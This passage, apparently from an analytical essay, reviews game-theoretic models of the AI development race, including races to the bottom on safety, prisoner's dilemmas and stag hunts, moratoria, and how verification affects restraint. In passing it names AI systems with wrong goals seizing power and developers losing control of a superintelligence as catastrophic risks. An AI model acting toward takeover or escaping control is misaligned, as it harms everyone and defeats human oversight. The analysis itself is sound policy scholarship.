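| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, danger falls or stays the same as enmity falls. In the middle column, however, danger is still a third of the way up its possible range when enmity is almost zero. Weak teams in this version take few precautions, because otherwise they would hardly ever win, and that keeps their scores just behind those of the strong teams. A strong team that took more care would lose to a weaker, more careless one. So even a strong team that hardly cares who wins cuts corners, to keep a reckless team from winning. When enmity is exactly zero, full safety for everyone is also an equilibrium. The two unselfish companies in the first section, each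 convinced that it was the more careful one, faced much the same problem.

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and µ and enmity are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

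The value of µ, which measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting, matters as much as enmity does. When µ is high, hardly any team cuts corners. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, because it depends mostly on the technology. They were more hopeful about lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, or about persuading teams to merge.

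### What rivals know about each other

Knowing more about a rival can be dangerous when the race is close. Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of a success worth 1. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is bigger than *e*. With an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster if its lead is 0.3, and takes no precautions if the teams are level.

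With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's run no risk of disaster. The risk is 33 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and 42 per cent if each also learns the other's. At lower enmity, learning the rival's capability can reduce the risk, because in many races one team finds that it is far enough ahead to be careful and still win.

All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck into the race. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, with payoffs like those of Armstrong and colleagues. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

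exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6, and practically always if it is 50. The earlier model is the limiting case as *m* goes to infinity.

A state gains little by cutting corners when luck decides most of the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less. Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the example they plot, where enmity is 0.9, letting each state see the other's capability makes the race riskier if *m* is above 6 and safer if it is below. Openness is therefore poor advice for a close race that everyone expects to end soon, but better advice when nobody is sure what works.

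They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast how long a bomb would take to build. Secrecy tightened, and spending rose to 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944. The project went ahead with its first test in 1945, although some of its physicists still had some fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

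Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of a race between states that could not see each other's capabilities is less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles in a hurry, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is behind and can't see its rival's capabilities. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. By 1965 they had over a thousand, so they built most of their missiles after learning how far ahead they were, when the model predicts they would relax. The model also concerns a technology that goes wrong in the hands of whoever develops it, whereas building more missiles made war more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, and the cases don't test the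 model.

One extension of the model seems closer to AI development. In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers, including those who lose, run risky tests during the race. When the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, the race becomes more dangerous. Taking more care lowers a state's own chance of winning, while its rival shares the benefit, so both states take too little.

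### The laggard's gamble

A state that is behind has to decide whether to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied this choice in a race over many periods. In each period, two states can deploy a technology they only partly understand, or hold off and learn more. Either state may make progress by chance. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without any risk of disaster, but its rival may win first. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, where *e* is enmity, again between 0 and 1.

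A cut-down version with a single decision shows how the trailing state might think. If it waits, suppose it will certainly lose. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is better when

*we* > *d*(1 − *e*)

At an enmity of 0.3, the state will race only if winning is more than twice as likely as disaster. At 0.9, it would race even if disaster were almost nine times as likely as winning, since disaster would leave it only slightly worse off than defeat.

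In Stafford and colleagues' full model, a laggard avoids safety risks if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to win even by taking them, and the danger is greatest when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes those risks while it is behind, and the danger falls if it draws level. They compare such a laggard to a runner who is some way back but could still win by taking a short cut. Runners further behind give up, and those at the front have less reason to risk disqualification. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) likewise reports that, in a laboratory AI race, players who were behind made more unsafe choices.

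In this model, making the technology safer can make disaster more likely, because states may deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent there is one in which the leader waits too. A breakthrough that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the total risk over the course of the race. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is higher, because bitter rivals would have deployed the technology anyway.

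This may be uncomfortable for AI companies that do safety research in order to race responsibly, but it doesn't show that the research is harmful. That depends on where a technology falls relative to thresholds nobody has measured.

If the laggard races out of desperation, the leader could offer it a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside authority to punish cheating, but only between some pairs of rivals.

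### Unsafe play that spreads by copying

In the models so far, the players all work out their best replies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players follow simple rules and tend to copy the rules that earn more.

The developers in the model race in pairs, within a population of a hundred. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, starting out safe and then copying what their rival did in the previous round. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a personal disaster that wipes out their gains. Occasionally, a developer compares itself with another and is likely to switch to the other's strategy if the other is doing better.

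Suppose that the race is short, so that the final prize dwarfs anything a developer earns on the way. Let unsafe developers be one and a half times as fast, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If the unit is the prize spread over the rounds a safe developer would need, the payoffs are roughly:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **A is unsafe** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

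An unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. It finishes in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 1.5 per round, but it keeps its gains only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.6 per round. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each per round. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe development takes over the population even though everyone would earn more if all developers were safe.

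Developers do better if all of them play safe than if all play unsafe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent at this speed. To see which rule spreads, Han and colleagues in effect asked which does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe play does better only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. They call the range between 33 and 78 per cent the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads even though all the developers would be better off playing safe. Below that range, unsafe play spreads and is also better for the developers as a group, and above it the same is true of safe play.

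The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent it is a stag hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival does best to be safe too. At 70 per cent, for instance, being unsafe against a safe rival yields 0.45, while being safe yields 0.5. Unsafe play still spreads in this range, because a safe developer gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one. An assurance that rivals were being careful would be enough to protect safety here, but below 67 per cent developers would also have to face some penalty for being unsafe.

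In a short race, conditionally safe developers don't change the boundaries, although similar tit-for-tat players help sustain cooperation in repeated games. By the time they react, the unsafe rival has a lead and goes on to take the prize. More competitors widen the dilemma zone, since one unsafe developer is enough to beat the rest.

In long races, by contrast, the prize is far away, so income along the way matters more, and an unsafe developer loses a round's income whenever it is caught. Safe and conditionally safe developers then do well unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of getting caught are low. Han and colleagues also find cases in which the group would gain if developers took more risk. A regulator would therefore have to know how close the finish is before acting. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later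 summary of this work, adds that punishing all unsafe developers can do more harm than good in some short races.

The zero in the table deserves more scrutiny than it gets, because it means that a safe developer receives none of the prize even if its unsafe rival has a disaster and drops out. That makes sense if the disaster ruins both developers, but in the main version of the model it ruins only the one that causes it. If the safe developer could then finish the race and collect the prize, being safe against an unsafe rival would be worth about 0.6, which is more than it could get by racing. The conclusion that a developer should respond to an unsafe rival by being unsafe too therefore depends on the assumption that the winner keeps the prize from others even after wrecking its own project.

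"Social welfare" in this model means the average payoff of the developers. It excludes people who are affected by the race but don't take part in it, so the boundary between harmful and useful risk-taking could be different for them.

### RAND returns to the prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI first.

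The country that comes first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, below one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the system, or war between great powers.

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B*, 0.2 for *x* and 10 for *c*, the expected payoffs are:

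| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because accelerating is dominant whenever *c* is less than the value of the improved chance of coming first, which is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 24 here. If *c* is larger, say 30, accelerating against a cautious rival yields 54, compared with 60 for also being cautious, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

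It also follows from these payoffs how much trust a country needs. It should hold back if the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

If a government rates the harm from a catastrophe at 30, it must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it holds back itself. If it rates the harm at 240, it need only be more than 10 per cent sure. Below 24, no amount of trust is enough. So a government that took the prospect of catastrophe seriously could be quite suspicious of its rival and still hold back.

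But if a country is certain that its rival will accelerate, it should accelerate too, however bad the catastrophe would be. This is because the model subtracts the whole of *c* from both countries' payoffs as soon as either accelerates, so joining in adds nothing to the danger and always gains 24. Abraham and colleagues conclude that Chicken is unrealistic for AGI because it would require odd conditions, such as a slower country being more likely to come first. They also acknowledge, as a limitation, that the game would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one. Suppose *c* is 10 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. Mutual acceleration is then worth 20, less than the 26 a country gets by holding back alone, and the game is Chicken. For a danger like losing control of a system built in haste, two hasty projects do seem worse than one. In *The Manhattan Trap*,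 Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reasons for racing already imply that the race defeats its own purpose. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a high enough risk of a shared disaster rules out perpetual racing.

The RAND model is also symmetrical, in that both countries have the same payoffs and the same opinion of the risks. In reality, one government might put *c* at 10 while the other puts it at 30. The less worried government would accelerate whatever the other did, and this alone would be enough to cause a race. The more worried government, knowing this, would accelerate too, even though it thought the outcome far worse than a joint slowdown.

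That is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize a shared assessment. They say the dilemma ends if both countries believe that the expected harm from haste exceeds the benefit of being first, and each knows that the other believes it. The countries then need verification, as in any stag hunt. A smaller gap between *A* and *B* would help, for instance if the country that came second could still share in the benefits. A higher *x* would also help, because countries have less reason to hurry if haste does little to win the race.

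Countries can also avoid racing if they choose repeatedly, at least while AGI is some way off. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again each round and earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives and ends the game. Two countries can agree to hold back and threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Suppose ordinary AI has the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other numbers are as before, with *c* at 10. The threat is strong enough to sustain restraint if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50 per cent, because a country that cheats then has an even chance of never being punished. An agreement that worked while AGI seemed distant could therefore break down once both sides think it is near.

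Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", and it is neutral about how large the dangers and rewards are. But they assume that governments guide their companies, and that a country can always go faster by moving resources away from managing risk.

### What each model needs from its players

The models differ in what drives the racing, but less than one might expect in what they require of the players:

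| Model | Is hostility necessary? | Is self-interest enough? | Who counts as one mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, but the more it hurts to lose, the greater the danger | Yes | Each development team |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No, though their examples use high enmity | Yes | Each state |
| Stafford and colleagues | No, but a laggard gambles only if defeat is bad enough | Yes | Each state |
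| Han and colleagues | No | Yes, and the players needn't plan ahead | Each developer, which follows one rule |
| Abraham and colleagues | No, coming first only has to pay more than coming second | Yes | Each country, together with its companies |

None of these five models therefore assumes hatred, contrary to what some critics say about race models. Self-interest is enough to make racing rational in all of them, and it isn't always necessary, since a player could also want to come first out of distrust of the other's precautions. Most of the models do, however, require that a player lose a good deal when a rival succeeds. People who cite them rarely say how they know that this loss is large compared with the loss from a disaster.

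The assumption that each competitor acts with a single mind is harder to defend, because a real project doesn't have one level of safety chosen by one person. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues would treat the physicist Edward Teller and the American government as one player. But Teller, who first worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests, while the government wanted the bomb before Germany had it.

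## Models in which restraint is the rational choice

In RAND's 2025 model, large enough harm from haste turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Other papers and essays, most of them from 2026, start from that possibility. Their players are as self-interested as those in the race models and hold back only because a catastrophe would hurt them too.

### One catastrophe for both sides

Take the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with −10 instead of what they would otherwise have got. If nobody races, there is no such risk. Racing against a rival that holds back is now worth, on average,

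5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*

Mutual restraint still gives each player 3, and racing against a restrained rival gives less than that once *q* exceeds 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If both race, each gets 1 − 11*q*. A player that holds back while its rival races gets −10*q*, which is always a little less. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racer, and above 13 per cent the game is a stag hunt.

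| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | A races alone | Both hold back | Both race | A holds back alone | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 | 3 | 0.45 | −0.5 | No level is enough |
| 15% | 2.75 | 3 | −0.65 | −1.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 2 | 3 | −1.2 | −2 | 44% |
| 50% | −2.5 | 3 | −4.5 | −5 | 8% |

The risk may also depend on how many players race. Suppose one racer brings a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and two bring 30 per cent. If B holds back, A still gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by holding back and −2.3 by racing (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10). Restraint is now dominant, so A should hold back even if it is sure that B won't. Game theorists call this kind of game Harmony. It arises here if the second racer adds more than about 7 percentage points to the risk.

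These results depend on what each player believes. A government that puts *q* at 5 per cent faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk, and will race even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. As in the RAND model, a more worried rival will then race too, unless it thinks a second racer adds enough to the danger. A rival that believes the figures of 20 and 30 per cent will hold back, because an expected payoff of −2 is the best it can get when the other government races.

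In the example, restraint is also perfectly safe. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even if both sides hold back, perhaps because of a third developer. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.35, and racing alone is the better choice until its risk reaches nearly 18 per cent. The case for restraint therefore depends on showing that racing adds a good deal to the danger, not just that advanced AI is dangerous.

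### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of racing believe. They grant the claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational, well informed about the technology and chiefly concerned with their own survival. They conclude that such states would face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

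If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have reason to strike American data centres before the project finished. America could race without much risk of war only if its adversaries failed to see what was at stake, if it could hide a project of that size, or if its adversaries expected to win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the premise, the second is unlikely, and under the third America can't count on winning.

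The winner of the race would have to control a system that, if it could defeat a superpower's armed forces, could also defeat the winner's own. The advantage would be decisive only if it came in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, but a sudden leap is also when developers are most likely to lose control. Even a controllable superintelligence would give a few people enormous power over their own country, and Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy would probably not survive that.

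The danger to democracy is the weakest of these as an argument from self-interest. It gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but the leaders who would gain power might see that as a reward. Treating the state as a single player hides this difference. The argument also does not apply to someone who expects AI to bring gradual gains in wealth and military strength. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

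Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar strategy in *Against racing to AGI*. They first present the race as its advocates see it, as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Then they list ways racing could lead to catastrophe. AI systems with the wrong goals might seize power, or a group might use obedient ones to dominate the world. Rivals might start a preventive war. Rapid change might cause one social breakdown after another, or people might hand over control little by little because competition rewards it.

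These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the rest. In a hypothetical case, five independent risks of 3 per cent each give a chance of about 14 per cent that at least one occurs. That is just enough to turn the textbook game into a stag hunt, though each risk is unlikely on its own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much winning is worth, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence its opponent's choice. This changes the game as well as the payoffs. In a stag hunt where country B can see country A's choice before making its own, A should hold back because B will then prefer to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma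 B would exploit A's restraint by racing.

Advocates of racing have a better reply than the one about dominance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report it fairly. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, may depend on having advanced systems to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI development also slows alignment research, and racing adds less risk than it seems to.

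### How bad doom is, compared with winning

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published by a philosophy teacher in August 2026, replies to two defenders of racing, Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner thought any arms control agreement would be unstable because a country could too easily break out of it. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same as using it, if the safety advocates are right. Ash added that a country that had held back couldn't retaliate afterwards, and concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

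In the essay's model, mutual restraint is worth 0. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to one is worth −*W*. If the winner loses control, everybody gets −*D*. With a chance *q* of that happening, racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is better than mutual restraint only if

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is therefore correct for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent.

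The formula doesn't include the cost of losing to a rival, and the essay presents this as an answer to Ash's fear of losing. The answer is only partial, because that fear raises the amount of trust each side needs, even though it can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. In an example where the chance of doom is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed depends on how bad losing is. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side must be at least 44 per cent sure that the other will hold back. That threshold rises to 62 per cent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and to 81 per cent if it is ten times as bad.

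The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and argues that an agreement is feasible given what the company heads themselves believe. At 10 per cent, the argument holds only if they think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that a leader might value superintelligence enormously because it could let them live more or less for ever. The essay's writer replied that governments weren't taking this into account but that company heads very well might be. The prospect of a longer life seems to be a reason for haste more than for winning, since a rival's success would presumably bring the same medicine.

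### A moratorium between unequal states

The essay treats the two sides as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either pauses to make its system safe or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The better choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm *C* from losing control of it. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* can exceed 1.

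In a simplified case, the states are evenly matched, a state that races is sure to beat one that pauses, and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so if one state pauses, the other does better to pause too once *C* exceeds about 2.3. If the loser would still receive 30 per cent of the benefits, a joint pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.3. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where a smaller prize for winning makes a moratorium easier to sustain. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be sure that racing would produce it.

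The model's possible results fall into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, they face a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard, which fears catastrophe less, races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, preemption is most likely when the states are nearly level. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, claims instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. They disagree because Roussel and colleagues assume that one side wins, whereas the Lawfare article assumes an arrangement under which both countries get the technology at about the same time and neither can dominate the other. If such an arrangement is possible, a close race is a good time to propose it.

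Subversion raises the problem of what to offer a country that is behind. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, used the model to criticise Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down for asking America to restrain itself while using export controls to keep China short of chips. According to the piece, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and a shortage of chips won't cause that. This may be too strong, since the laggard races only because it has some chance of overtaking, and fewer chips would reduce that chance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and recommends threatening "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Stafford and Trager's pact, in which the leader shares technology, works only if the gap between leader and laggard is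 neither too small nor too large.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some disaster on that scale. The figure is a judgement, and a government could reasonably choose a lower one. As evidence of growing concern, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But the model concerns what governments believe, and a government may not share its citizens' fears. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is currently limited.

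### Companies that slow down for profit

States may hold back to survive, but a company answers to investors, who may care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or society's readiness, rises steadily at a lower speed. While both firms stay below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if the two advance together, both earn more.

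Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced at full speed, and the safety threshold rises at half that speed. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without any risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, but also some chance each year of losing everything. If that chance is constant, the firms do better by keeping pace together whenever it is above 5 per cent a year. If safety advances at four-fifths of full speed, the cutoff falls to 2 per cent.

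Either firm might still gain by pulling ahead, so their joint interest doesn't determine what they do. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current positions of the two firms and the current state of safety. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint by firms that are level with each other isn't. If the risk is in a middle range, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour pacing. But at low enough risk, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances at nearly the maximum speed of AI progress.

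In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may go somewhat past the safety threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level stop if they are slightly past the threshold but keep racing if they are far past it. They probably keep racing because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait for safety to catch up would also be risky. A company that intends to slow down later may therefore find that doing so is no longer in its interest.

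These firms would fit Stout's description of a functional psychopath, since they wouldn't care if a disaster killed everyone else. They slow down anyway because the disaster would end their own profits. In Han and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If an accident bankrupted one AI company and left its customers to its competitors, the competitors would have no such reason to slow down.

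### From sabotage to cooperation

RAND published another game-theoretic study of the race in June 2026. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough, then repeated rounds, and then the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable.

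His last extension works the other way. It includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous technology, and these could lead the two countries to cooperate on non-proliferation. Even small risks can matter if they accumulate. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 15 per cent over eight years, enough to pass the threshold in the textbook game for a government that looks that far ahead. One that looks only to the next election would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. (A separate proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would use the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing.)

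Governments can have reasons to cooperate on AI even if they don't fear catastrophe. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the AI competition between America and China to a stag hunt, partly because both could gain from commerce. They also mention avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. These goals are more modest than stopping superintelligence.

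### Playing more than once

Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model, which is surprising because in the standard theory it is the main way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players repeatedly face the textbook payoffs, without the catastrophe. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

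Steady cooperation yields 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Two selfish players can sustain cooperation if each cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. Even a modest risk of catastrophe makes cooperation much easier to sustain. If racing carries a 10 per cent chance of the −10 catastrophe, a single round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the weight each player must give the next round falls from 0.5 to about 0.14.

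The condition assumes that every round has the same payoffs. In a technology race, as in the short races that Han and colleagues model, cheating may give one side a lead that retaliation can't undo. This could explain why repetition doesn't encourage restraint in some models of the AI race.

It also assumes that the victim always finds out. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* in each round and the other player has no other way of knowing. The condition becomes

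δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*)

For restraint to be rational, the future must have a weight of at least 0.67 if the chance of getting caught is 50 per cent, and at least 0.91 if it is 10 per cent. Delayed detection also raises the required weight. If cheating always comes to light but only after two rounds, the weight must be at least 0.71, and after four rounds, 0.84. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

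In a stag hunt, by contrast, inspectors can be enough without any threat of retaliation, because each side only needs reassurance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, uses this reasoning to propose shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust.

Martin and Kelly (2026) wrote a two-part article for Just Security, a website on law and national security. The first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claims that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop such systems. The first claim depends on the second unless the game is Harmony, in which each country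 does best by showing restraint whatever the other does.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says such assurance is unavailable. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, racing could be rational even in a stag hunt. But a government that fears catastrophe enough can hold back without being sure of its rival, so fairly poor verification could be enough. Verification would have to be much better for a government that thinks the risk is only just above the threshold.

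Katzke and Futerman were optimistic on this point because they expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI and to have few connections to the rest of the economy. That now looks doubtful, since the companies at the frontier serve millions of customers and can use the same kinds of data centres to train new models. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. Although satellites could count missiles, no instrument yet measures how fast AI is improving itself.

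### Stopping first

Advocates of an AI pause often complain that their opponents respond to a different proposal. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and an opponent keeps asking what happens if America pauses and China doesn't. In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI safety seriously debated having America pause alone.

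Alexander began the exchange with *Against SURA* (2026). SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop whatever others do, and that worried employees must resign, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. His first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, is for the careful companies to be ahead when the dangerous moment comes. They would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, say two or six months, and use the time for alignment research with the most advanced systems available. They would release a superintelligence just before less careful companies could release one. Alexander fears that if the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead left for that later pause.

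Alexander is right that SURA asks a lot of people if they act only from self-interest. In Harmony, stopping is a player's best choice whatever the others do, but that isn't true in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. SURA's supporters don't rely only on self-interest, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone, and that "someone else will do it" isn't one. Sen called this kind of rule a commitment, and it doesn't depend on what anyone else chooses. Mowshowitz also thinks that employees who quit and sound the alarm help bring about a pause, but he agrees with Alexander that it makes sense to prepare for both plans.

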